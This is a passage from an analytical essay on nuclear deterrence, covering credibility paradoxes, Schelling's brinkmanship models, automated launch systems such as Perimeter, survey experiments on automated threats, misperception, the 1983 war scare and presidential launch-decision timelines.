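Lewis agreed with Kavka about the logic but thought the paradox had nothing to do with actual American policy. It requires a leader who knows that retaliation would achieve nothing, and Lewis argued that nobody could know this. After a large attack, a president would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but not how much of the country would survive the fallout and economic collapse, or what the enemy meant to do next. A counterattack might destroy weapons the enemy had not yet fired, or help to stop the war. It might also provoke another attack that the country could have avoided.

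A president could therefore intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it seemed right at the time. Lewis thought this would deter perfectly well, because even a strike aimed only at unfired missiles would devastate the country around them. Kavka and Kenny replied that a threat of all-out vengeance was still needed in the background to stop the enemy from escalating to the worst kind of attack. Lewis admitted that the United States had plans for massive retaliation, but denied that having a plan shows an intention to use it. He noted that the plans frightened the enemy anyway.

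His argument is persuasive for the case he had in mind, a direct attack on a country with a huge arsenal. He said that deterrence was easy "given an arsenal like ours and an enemy like ours". A state with a few vulnerable missiles has less reason for confidence, and so does a state threatening nuclear war over a distant ally.

### Giving up control

Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) listed four ways to make a doubtful threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he will lose if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) became the best-known treatment of such tactics.

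The usual illustration of binding oneself is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each would prefer losing to a crash, so neither can easily convince the other that he will keep going. But if one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so the other will swerve because the only alternative is a crash.

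Throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver sees it happen, believes there is no spare, and can still steer. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, neither can prevent the crash. A government that gives up its ability to back down runs the same risk, because its opponent may have done so too, or may not have understood the signal.

Governments have tried less drastic versions. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) mentions public threats that would embarrass a leader who backed down, forces on hair-trigger alert, and predelegation to military commanders. With all of these, someone can still refuse to launch, and an opponent may hope that this person will see, when the moment comes, that launching makes no sense.

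### Leaving something to chance

Schelling's other solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". His two climbers use it when they move closer to the edge of the cliff, and a government might use it by sending warships into a crowded sea. An essay on the History News Network describes this as using probability to divide an indivisible threat. The threatener cannot start part of a war but can, at least in theory, choose how large a risk of war to create.

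Suppose one side would lose 20 by yielding in a crisis, 1,000 in a war, and nothing by standing firm without a war. If standing firm carries a risk *r* of war, the expected loss is *r* × 1,000. The side should stand firm only if this is less than 20, which means *r* must be below 20 / 1,000, or 2%.

Now suppose yielding would cost the other side 50, so it will accept a risk of war of up to 5%. A step that creates a 3% risk gives each side an expected loss of 30. That is less than the other side would lose by yielding, so its threat to take the step is believable. The first side would lose only 20 by yielding, so it should back down. The side with more at stake wins without threatening to start a war deliberately.

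The risk can build up over several steps. If each step carries a 0.5% risk of war, a side with a 2% limit might accept every one of them, because each risk seems small compared with the harm of yielding and the risks already survived no longer count. Over five steps, the combined chance of war is about 2.5%, more than that side would have accepted at the start. Leaders also cannot set the risk at exactly 3% or know the opponent's limit.

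Scholars disagree about whether nuclear brinkmanship works. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a statistical and historical study by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons help states do more than defend themselves. Sceptics also point to the 1999 Kargil war, in which Pakistan's nuclear arsenal did not persuade India to give up territory. Those who think brinkmanship works reply that leaders who cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still raise the risk of one.

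Pauly and McDermott object that someone still has to decide whether to escalate. This objection applies to most such threats, but they make an exception for a doomsday machine, which would launch without a human decision.

### Automation as the limiting case

An automated launch system, once switched on, can start a nuclear launch without a further human decision. It is the extreme form of throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. The system launches when its conditions are met, even if launching would be suicidal, unless its designers have programmed it to take that into account.

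Such a system also avoids the problem Gauthier could not solve. A rational leader may be unable to intend a pointless massacre, but he can switch on a machine that would carry one out. MacIntosh similarly argues that it can be rational to build a "deadman switch", a mechanism whose later behaviour serves no purpose, if having it is useful now.

The leader still has to be willing to switch on the automated system, and the opponent has to believe that he has done so. Without an override, nobody can stop a mistaken launch, but including one weakens the threat because the opponent can hope that someone will use it. Lewis's version of deterrence was acceptable because the president would judge, after an attack, whether a counterattack could still do any good. An automated system gives up that judgment and applies conditions that someone wrote before the war began.

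### Perimeter

The nearest real example is a Soviet system named Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had activated it, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leaders. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

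People disagree about how automatic this makes Perimeter. In Schwartz and Horowitz's account, a person in the bunker still has to act, so Perimeter does not meet the definition of an automated launch system. The doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, to which it is often compared, would have destroyed the world with no further human action. Perimeter looks more like predelegation in which a machine controls when the delegated authority takes effect. Schwartz and Horowitz call it "semi-autonomous" and elsewhere use it as an example of delegating authority to commanders. They say only that it may still be active in some form.

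On this account, Perimeter required both an explosion and a loss of contact with Moscow, so a false radar warning alone would not have triggered it. It might have made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who trusted the system could wait out a doubtful warning, knowing that his death would not prevent retaliation. But an accidental explosion combined with a communications failure might have met its conditions, and the official in the bunker would have had very little other information.

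Perimeter was also a poor example of throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. A commitment can deter an opponent only if the opponent knows about it, and the Soviet government did not announce Perimeter during the Cold War.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, a 2019 article by the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, starts from the claim that an attack would soon leave too little time to respond. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise it, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and underwater drones might cripple American command and control before a president could order retaliation, or rush him into a bad decision. In Lowther and McGiffin's argument, an enemy that expected this might be tempted to strike, and a system that ensured retaliation would remove the temptation.

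Even if warning time is shrinking, that would justify automating retaliation only if the country would be unable to retaliate after the attack. If submarines survive and someone with authority can reach them, retaliation can wait. The government could also invest in communications that would survive an attack, or use predelegation, which has its own dangers but keeps a person in the decision.

An automated system's requirements and risks depend on what triggers it. A machine that waits for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter reportedly did, needs sensors and communications that survive them, but it does not need to be fast. A machine that has to launch before the first warhead arrives must act on warnings alone, so a false alarm could start a war. The argument that leaders have less and less time to decide favours this more dangerous design, unless the aim is only to ensure retaliation after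 they are dead.

Critics also doubt that the software would be reliable. Schwartz and Horowitz give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, on which an automated flight-control system caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Engineers can inspect the instructions in a rule-based program, but machine-learning systems find patterns in past data, and their reasoning is often hard to follow. There is also almost no data from real nuclear wars to train them on.

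Speed makes errors harder to correct. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but nobody could undo a nuclear launch. Schwartz and Horowitz report that nearly all scholars, including those relatively optimistic about AI, see a substantial risk in removing people from decisions to use nuclear weapons.

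The proposal appeals more to a state whose leaders fear that a first strike could kill them and cut their communications, because such a state gains more from assured retaliation than the United States does. It may also have fewer sensors to tell a real attack from a false alarm.

### Three experiments on automated threats

Nobody has tested an automated nuclear threat in a real crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz asked British citizens and Members of Parliament to imagine one. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to adjust the theory to fit the results.

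The scenario is set in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that the United Kingdom has promised to defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. The researchers chose Russia partly because it has made no public pledge to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons.

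In the first study, in September 2023, 800 UK citizens recruited through the survey company Prolific were randomly assigned to different versions of the threat. In the ordinary version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, Russian artificial intelligence would launch a nuclear weapon if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Participants were told in both versions that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated version that the system was on.

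Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. The average estimate was 12.3 percentage points higher for the automated threat than for the ordinary one. More participants also strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated (20%, compared with 10.9%). Even so, 42% to 47% of participants supported crossing it, depending on the version.

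The first study's wording may have exaggerated the effect, because participants told that a computer had the final say might reasonably conclude that no one could stop the launch. In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 citizens and removed the sentences about who made the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more credible. They were again less willing to cross the line, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

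The third study, in October 2024, used the milder wording with 117 MPs. Because the group was small, each MP read both versions, in random order. The MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. If automation made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. Yet the MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% for both versions.

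| Effect of automating the threat | Study 1: 800 citizens | Study 2: about 1,060 citizens | Study 3: 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

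The MPs' answers do not fit the theory very well. Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to make people back down by making the threat more believable. The MPs did become less willing to fight, but they did not find the automated threat more believable. The researchers suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates because the system was unfamiliar, and so chose to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, the MPs may have thought that an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. MPs who read both versions could also guess what the researchers were comparing.

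The results about accidents suggest another problem. In the first study, automation raised the perceived risk of nuclear use by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line, and by over 13 points even if it did not. Someone who only wanted to minimise the chance of a nuclear strike would therefore have no more reason to obey the automated threat than the ordinary one. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of accidents might still push people to back down. That would make sense if backing down led Russia to switch the system off, but the scenario does not guarantee that.

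Automating the threat did not significantly change how threatening participants found Russia, or how much they supported military spending or nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected it to harden attitudes on all three. They point out that opinions were already so strong after any nuclear threat that there was little room for further change. If the result holds, a government that automates its threats might face milder political consequences than Schwartz and Horowitz predicted.

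Participants in all three studies were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat. A real government would have to convince its opponent that it had handed the decision to a machine, and the opponent would have good reason to suspect a bluff. The scenario also concerns an aggressor trying to keep conquered territory, so the results do not show whether an American dead hand would deter a nuclear attack on the United States, a case in which the threat of retaliation is already much more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that states should not adopt these systems but should prepare for opponents who might.

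### Fewer attacks, more accidents

Even if automated threats are more credible, a government would have to weigh the attacks they prevent against the accidents they cause. Suppose a country faces a 0.1% chance each year of a deliberate nuclear attack, and an automated system would halve that risk to 0.05% but add a 0.1% yearly chance of an accidental launch that starts a nuclear war. The total yearly risk would rise from 0.1% to about 0.15%. Over fifty years, the chance of nuclear war would rise from about 4.9% to 7.2%.

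The numbers are invented, but they show what the system would have to achieve. If it halves the risk of attack, it reduces the total risk only if its accident risk stays below 0.05% a year, or one accident in 2,000 years. Even if it prevented every deliberate attack, an accident risk above 0.1% a year would increase the total. Automating deterrence has less benefit when deterrence already works well.

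A leader might switch the system on only in a crisis, when the risk of attack is much higher. If that risk were 4% and automation halved it, the system would reduce the total risk as long as its own accident risk during the crisis was below 2%. This is probably the best case for automation, but it assumes that the system deters the opponent rather than provoking an attack, and that accidents are no more common when forces are on alert.

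A government could run the system for fifty years without an accident and still not know whether it was safe enough or whether it had made nuclear war more likely. If the risk of an accident were 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through fifty years without one would be about 95%. With half that risk, the chance would be about 98%, so an accident-free record would do little to show which risk was the true one.

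## Misreading an opponent, and the fear of being struck first

A government that keeps people in charge of its nuclear weapons still relies on them to read the opponent correctly. They need to know what the opponent wants and fears, what its forces can do, and what it believes about their government. Nobody gets all of this exactly right, but a leader's perception is accurate enough if correcting the remaining errors would not change the decision.

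*Deterrence and Perception*, by the American political scientist Robert Jervis, describes several threats that failed because one side misjudged the other. President Theodore Roosevelt warned the factions fighting in Cuba that he would send troops if they damaged American property. Both factions thought American intervention would help them, so they began damaging it. In 1941 Japan's leaders knew that the United States would fight if they attacked Pearl Harbor, but many of them expected a limited war and then a settlement. To deter them, the United States needed to show that it would keep fighting after early defeats, but American leaders thought this was already obvious. In 1950, as American forces advanced through North Korea, Chinese leaders feared that China would be threatened next and sent in their own army. American leaders had no plan to threaten China and assumed everyone knew this.

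Misperception can also prevent an attack. In the 1930s British officials expected each ton of German bombs to do 25 times as much harm as it actually would, and they wrongly believed that Hitler had built his air force to destroy cities. These mistakes made them more reluctant to confront him. Jervis calls this self-deterrence, because Germany's efforts to frighten Britain explain only a small part of that reluctance.

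### How leaders misread evidence

In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) begins by claiming that decision-makers fit new information into what they already believe. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman asked people to identify playing cards, some in the wrong colour, such as a red spade. People took longer to recognise the odd cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones.

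Fitting new evidence to existing beliefs is not always irrational. Scientists who dropped a theory at every odd result would make no progress, and evidence about another state's intentions is nearly always ambiguous. Jervis pointed out that Winston Churchill, though right about Hitler, was no more open-minded than Neville Chamberlain, because both men fitted each of Hitler's actions to what they already believed. Still, Jervis thought leaders err more often by clinging to a view than by giving it up too easily.

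People also tend not to notice that their beliefs shape how they interpret events, so they count each event as new evidence for those beliefs. Suppose a leader puts the chance of an attack at 10% and then receives three reports that are equally likely whether or not an attack is coming. The estimate should stay at 10%. If the leader treats each report as twice as likely if an attack is coming, the estimate rises to 47%.

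Governments also tend to see one another as more centralised and coordinated than they are, because they see a policy but not the quarrels and accidents behind it. In the late 1880s, American and German agents in Samoa provoked one another while their governments were trying to settle the dispute. Each government assumed that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. In a nuclear crisis, a government could make the same mistake and take a lost aircraft for a deliberate probe. Schelling (1980), in *Threat That Leaves Something to Chance*, notes that a government's decision in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room.

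Leaders who are not hiding their intentions tend to assume that others can see them. A leader who thinks his peaceful aims are obvious has trouble believing that an opponent is arming out of fear, so he concludes that the opponent must be planning an attack.

Jervis suspected that leaders overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. He based this on his impression of history rather than a count of cases, and historians write more about quarrels than about quiet relations. He also doubted that leaders should always correct for this tendency, because a government might reasonably accept some unnecessary tension to avoid trusting an aggressor.

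### Spirals of fear and failures to deter

A state that arms to protect itself often makes its neighbours less safe, even if it does not want to attack them. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. The neighbours may arm in response, and the first state may take that as proof that it was right to worry. Each government sees its own weapons as defensive and the others' as a threat.

A failure to deter works differently. The opponent really does want to attack or expand, and does so because the defender looks weak or unwilling to fight. From outside, both kinds of opponent may be building missiles and making angry speeches, but they call for different responses:

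| Defender's policy | If the opponent is mainly afraid | If the opponent is mainly aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Firm threats and more weapons | It becomes more afraid and arms further | It is more likely to hold back |
| Reassurance and restraint | Tension may fall | It may see weakness and demand more |

In the American debate of the 1960s, the spiral theorists wanted to reassure the Soviet Union and the deterrence theorists wanted to stand firm. Jervis argued that the two groups disagreed less about how states behave than about what the Soviet Union wanted. He criticised the spiral theorists for assuming, with little evidence, that Soviet leaders were basically satisfied and acting out of fear.

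An opponent can be both frightened and ambitious, which makes the choice even harder. Jervis adds that people often avoid seeing this trade-off. A leader who dreads war may persuade himself that concessions would do little harm, while one who hates to concede may decide that standing firm is unlikely to cause a war.

### When waiting looks more dangerous than attacking

As the first section showed, a leader who expects an enemy first strike has less reason to wait. Suppose a government values peace at 0, expects to lose 50 if it strikes first, and expects to lose 100 if the opponent does. If it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is *q*, its expected loss from waiting is *q* × 100, so striking first is better when *q* is above 50%. If it expected to lose only 20 by striking first, the threshold would fall to 20%.

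Ellsberg (1960) called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. When peace is worth 0, it equals the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 100%, and the government gains nothing by striking first even if it is certain of an attack. The threshold is lower for a government that expects to lose something even without a war. If it would lose 20 in peace, the threshold falls from 50% to (50 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 37.5%.

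Ellsberg used the idea to criticise a plan to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would do little to punish a Soviet surprise attack, because the Soviet Union could destroy them first. They would mainly make an American first strike more damaging. If they doubled the Soviet loss from being struck first, from 100 to 200, the Soviet threshold would fall from 50% to 25%. Soviet leaders would also have more reason to expect an American attack, since the Americans would gain more by going first. Submarines and mobile missiles have the opposite effect, because they are more likely to survive an attack.

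In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989), RAND researcher Davis argued that analysts paid too much attention to the vulnerability of weapons and too little to the leader's state of mind. He wrote short stories that led plausibly to a first strike and compared them with psychological research. In most of the stories, leaders attacked out of desperation or fatalism because they had decided that total war was inevitable or that the enemy would almost certainly strike first. Davis called the study a think piece and accepted that nobody could test such models of leaders' decisions against real cases.

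Both arguments fit Ellsberg's calculation. The weapons largely determine the threshold, and Davis's fatalistic leader has a high *q*. If he puts the chance of attack at 90%, a threshold of 50% will not restrain him, but one close to 100% might.

### When fears feed on each other

Ellsberg's calculation takes *q* as given, but each side's estimate of *q* depends partly on what it thinks the other expects. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears the other will, or because he thinks the other fears that he will. Schelling asked whether calculation alone could turn two small fears into a large one. The answer matters for inadvertent nuclear war, a war that no government intended before the crisis.

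In his first model, each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5. Peace is therefore the best outcome for both sides. Each also has a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, because of an irrational leader, a mistake or an unauthorised launch.

If that chance is 20% for each side, trying to keep the peace is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to each, because the payoffs from the two possible one-sided attacks cancel out. Attacking is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Neither side chooses to attack, and each can see that the other has no reason to. The basic 20% risks remain, but fear does not add to them, however long the chain of "he thinks that I think" becomes.

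If the chance is 80% for each side, trying to keep the peace is worth 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, while attacking is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. So each side attacks and both get 0, although both would have been better off trying to keep the peace. They are instrumentally rational and understand their situation perfectly, but neither can rely on the other to hold back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

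With these payoffs, the limit is 50%. If only one side's risk is above it, the other side attacks in self-defence, and the first side, expecting this, attacks too. In this model, either both sides attack deliberately or neither does.

Schelling found that a side may benefit from losing its ability to surprise the other. Suppose A has a 20% chance of attacking by mistake and B has a 60% chance. A's expected payoff is higher from attacking (0.2) than from waiting (0.12), but B knows this and attacks as well, so both get 0. If A could not achieve surprise, it would gain nothing by attacking. It would wait, B could safely do the same, and A's expected payoff would be 0.08. A state might therefore gain by paying for its rival's alarm system. Schelling compares this to two distrustful business partners who put separate padlocks on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should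 buy it for him so that they can do business.

Fears do compound when each side reacts by becoming more likely to attack instead of firmly deciding whether to attack. If the armed homeowner is nervous, his nervousness frightens the burglar, whose reaction frightens him further, and both become more likely to shoot without either choosing to.

Warning systems can produce the same effect without panic. While Schelling was working on the paper, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described how two bomber fleets launched because of false alarms might meet over the Arctic and take each other as proof of war. In Schelling's second model, each side can adjust how much evidence it needs before it retaliates. Requiring less evidence makes a side less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber. When its opponent seems more likely to attack, a side has reason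 to require less evidence, which makes it more dangerous to the opponent.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can level off or keep rising. Suppose each of two sides, A and B, has a 2% chance of launching by mistake when it feels safe, and adds half of whatever risk it sees in the other. Both go from 2% to 3%, then to 3.5%, and settle at 4%. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's risk, they settle at 20%. If each adds all of it, the risks keep rising. One side can stop the rise by not reacting to the other. If A adds one and a half times B's risk but B does not react to A, B stays at 2% and A settles at 5%.

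Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces this model to the economics Schelling learned as a young man. Schelling had studied how national income and spending adjust to each other, and he applied the same mathematics to two nervous governments. The system is stable if it returns to its resting point after a shock, as a rocking dish does.

Wilson also observes that each side in this version expects the other's risk to stay constant, even though it keeps changing, which makes the players rational only in a limited way. Better foresight would not necessarily make the two sides safer. Schelling found that governments that understand each other's warning technology, but cannot see how much evidence the other requires, could end up at the same dangerous settings. Both would be safer if both demanded more evidence, but neither gains by doing so alone.

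The two sides could agree to demand more evidence before acting on a warning, but neither could easily check that the other was complying. Inspectors who can count radars still cannot see how long officers will wait to be sure. Schelling thought each side might do better to spend money on making warning systems more accurate, including the other side's. This would not always help, because some improvements could lead each side to choose settings that produce more false alarms.

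### What better surveillance would change

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would photograph each other's territory from the air. Schelling saw that a government with no plan to attack should want its opponent to know that, because an opponent that can see nobody is preparing a strike has less reason to fear one.

But surveillance can also find the weapons a state has hidden to protect its ability to retaliate. Suppose one side learns to track the other's mobile missiles and submarines. It now expects less retaliation if it strikes first, so its loss from striking first might fall from 50 to 20, which lowers its threshold from 50% to 20%. The side being watched might now expect to lose 150 rather than 100 if it is struck first. If its loss from striking first stays at 50, its threshold falls from 50% to 33%. Surveillance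 reduces the danger only if it lowers each side's estimate of the chance of attack by more than it lowers that side's threshold.

The number of weapons matters too. Schelling supposed that a government wants 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. The attacker needs about 800 missiles to reduce a force of 400 to 100. If better tracking raised the chance to 75%, 400 attacking missiles would be enough.

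Submarines are a harder target because even one survivor can do enormous damage. If a state has ten at sea and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 35%. At 99% each, the chance rises to about 90%. These figures assume that each attack is independent, but a new sensor that worked on one submarine might well work on all of them, and a countermeasure that defeated it once might defeat it everywhere.

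Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that more accurate weapons and better sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Defenders can respond with decoys, jamming or more launchers. An attacker would also have to trust an untested operation to find and hit nearly everything at once. Jervis raised a similar objection to fears in the early 1980s that Soviet missiles could destroy American silos. The calculations behind those fears assumed, for example, that hundreds of missiles would arrive in a coordinated salvo and be as accurate in war as on a test range.

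These doubts may do little to reassure the side being watched, because it does not know exactly what the opponent can see. It may adopt launch on warning to protect weapons that are in fact still safe.

### RYaN and the war scare of 1983

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, ordered Soviet intelligence officers to look for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The programme was called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Much of the public evidence comes from East German files, a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, and Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British.

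The Board's report, declassified in 2015, describes a KGB computer model that compared the two superpowers using about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data. The model set American strength at 100. The officials who ran it considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 or above and dangerously inferior below 40, and in 1984 they calculated a Soviet score of 45. A falling score might show that the Soviet Union was getting weaker, but it was poor evidence that the United States intended to attack. The officials had built in the assumption that a strong enough United States would be tempted to attack.

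Officers abroad worked from lists of warning signs. Moscow asked the London station to count lit windows and parked cars at government buildings, and to watch for rises in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were not paid. It also asked the station to watch church leaders and bankers, because it expected the government to warn them in advance. This fits Jervis's claim that outsiders think other governments are better coordinated than they are.

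Gordievsky said that officers had to report alarming signs even when they did not believe them. An officer who left one out risked looking negligent. Moscow then treated the reports as evidence of danger and asked for more. If ten embassies report late-night lights because headquarters asked them to look, their reports are not independent confirmation of danger.

By the autumn of 1983, relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, a Soviet satellite had given a false warning of American missile launches, and the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet leaders feared that the missiles could hit Moscow within minutes, though the Americans said Moscow was out of range. From 7 to 11 November, NATO ran Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures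 for releasing nuclear weapons. The exercise included new message formats and periods of radio silence.

Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. According to Gordievsky, Moscow also sent its stations an urgent message that wrongly reported an alert at American bases. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer for the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity but advised against raising the American alert level. In Schelling's second model, this meant the two alerts could not drive each other higher, because the Americans did not react. The Advisory Board concluded that American officers had acted on instinct because nobody had told them how frightened Soviet leaders might be.

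Historians disagree about how close this came to war. The Board thought the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" without meaning to. But in May 1984, American intelligence agencies had judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, and that much of the alarm was propaganda against the Pershing missiles. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles used Warsaw Pact records to argue that Soviet officers followed the exercise and knew it was only an exercise. In his account, RYaN was still being built and was far from a working alarm system. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported that NATO was not preparing for war.

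There is strong evidence that Soviet leaders feared an American attack in the early 1980s, but much weaker evidence that they thought Able Archer was the start of one. A government may put its forces on alert as a precaution against an attack it considers unlikely. No published Politburo record shows the leadership discussing a pre-emptive strike during the week of Able Archer, but many Soviet military and intelligence files remain closed.

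President Reagan had assumed that America's peaceful intentions were clear to everyone. On 18 November 1983 he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that someone should tell them nobody in Washington intended one. In his memoirs he recalled being surprised to learn that many senior Soviet officials were genuinely afraid of the United States.

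## How little time there is to decide, and how false alarms are caught

In November 1983 Leonard Perroots had several days to watch the Soviet alert before it faded, but a president who hears that missiles are already in the air has minutes to decide. The number of minutes depends on where the missiles came from, how long officers take to check the warning, and whether retaliation has to begin before the first warhead explodes.

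### A missile attack from Russia, minute by minute

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair drew up a timeline for a Russian missile attack on the United States. Blair had been a launch officer for American land-based missiles and later became a prominent critic of launch on warning.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the hot exhaust and sends the data to the warning centres |
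| 4 | Warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president and recommends a response |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and computers predict their targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
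| 17–17.5 | The president gives an order and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room sends out the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews check that the order is genuine and prepare the missiles |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles fire |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

The president has about seven of the thirty minutes to decide, and the evidence is incomplete for part of that time. If the radars do not confirm the attack until minute 15, the president has only two minutes left to act on the confirmation.

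Other estimates differ mainly because analysts subtract different things from the half-hour. Brown, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, subtracts only the time needed to launch, which he puts at twelve minutes for submarines and two for land-based missiles. That leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes. The Congressional Research Service (2024) estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three minutes at best, because most of the half-hour is spent confirming that the attack is real and getting the missiles out of their silos in time.

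The president may also be short of advice. Blair reports that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the conference in time, and that those who do join speak only if the president asks for their views. At Congress's request, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) studied the problem for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, they found that most of the people likely to take part had little experience of the process. The Congressional Research Service (2018) quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, as saying the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision."

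Mistakes can also happen after the decision. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command passed on a practice launch order as a real one. Nobody can call back missiles launched on a real order.

Chambers and colleagues object to treating the process as a countdown to a launch, because a president can move back and forth between the evidence and the options, and can always wait or refuse.

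### A missile from a nearby submarine

A submarine can fire from much closer. A simple formula gives the approximate flight time of a ballistic missile, which coasts unpowered for most of its flight:

*t* = √(2*R* × tan *θ* / *g*)

Here *R* is the distance to the target, *θ* is the launch angle above the horizontal, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula ignores air resistance, the curve of the Earth and engine burn time. For a target 2,000 km away and a launch angle of 45 degrees, it gives a little under 11 minutes. The engine burn might add a minute or two, for a total of about 12 minutes.

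Blair's procedure does not fit into 12 minutes. It takes 15 even if the president decides instantly, because the briefing ends at minute 10 and the first land-based missile leaves five minutes after the president's order. If officers instead gave the president a one-minute briefing as soon as the warning teams reported at minute 4, about two minutes would remain for the decision. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimate that there is effectively no time between confirming a launch from a nearby submarine and having to order a coordinated response.

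The first target might be Washington. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on national leaders the most worrying threat where decision time is concerned. If the president were killed, the law provides successors, but officers would have to find one and connect that person to the nuclear forces. A president who doubts they could do so has a reason to order a launch early.

### The pressure to use missiles before losing them

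Launch on warning matters most for missiles in silos. A bomber can take off when a warning comes, and a submarine on patrol is already hidden, but a missile in a silo can only stay there or fire. In Blair's timeline, the American submarines start firing only several minutes after the first Russian warheads explode. The seven-minute limit on deliberation therefore comes from the land-based missiles. If the president lets minute 17 pass and the attack is real, the country may lose most of those missiles but not its submarines.

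The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, cites a 1968 history in which the US Strategic Air Command suggested launching on warning as the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at its silos. In a 1975 report, RAND estimated that US missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Launch on warning became part of the official war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

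Chambers and colleagues emphasise that this is an option, not a commitment. Successive administrations have said that they do not rely on it, and an attack that threatened only a few silos would create little pressure to use it. The pressure would be severe only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed, which Chambers and colleagues consider extremely unlikely. They still want to keep the option, because an attacker who cannot be sure of destroying the missiles in their silos has less reason to try.

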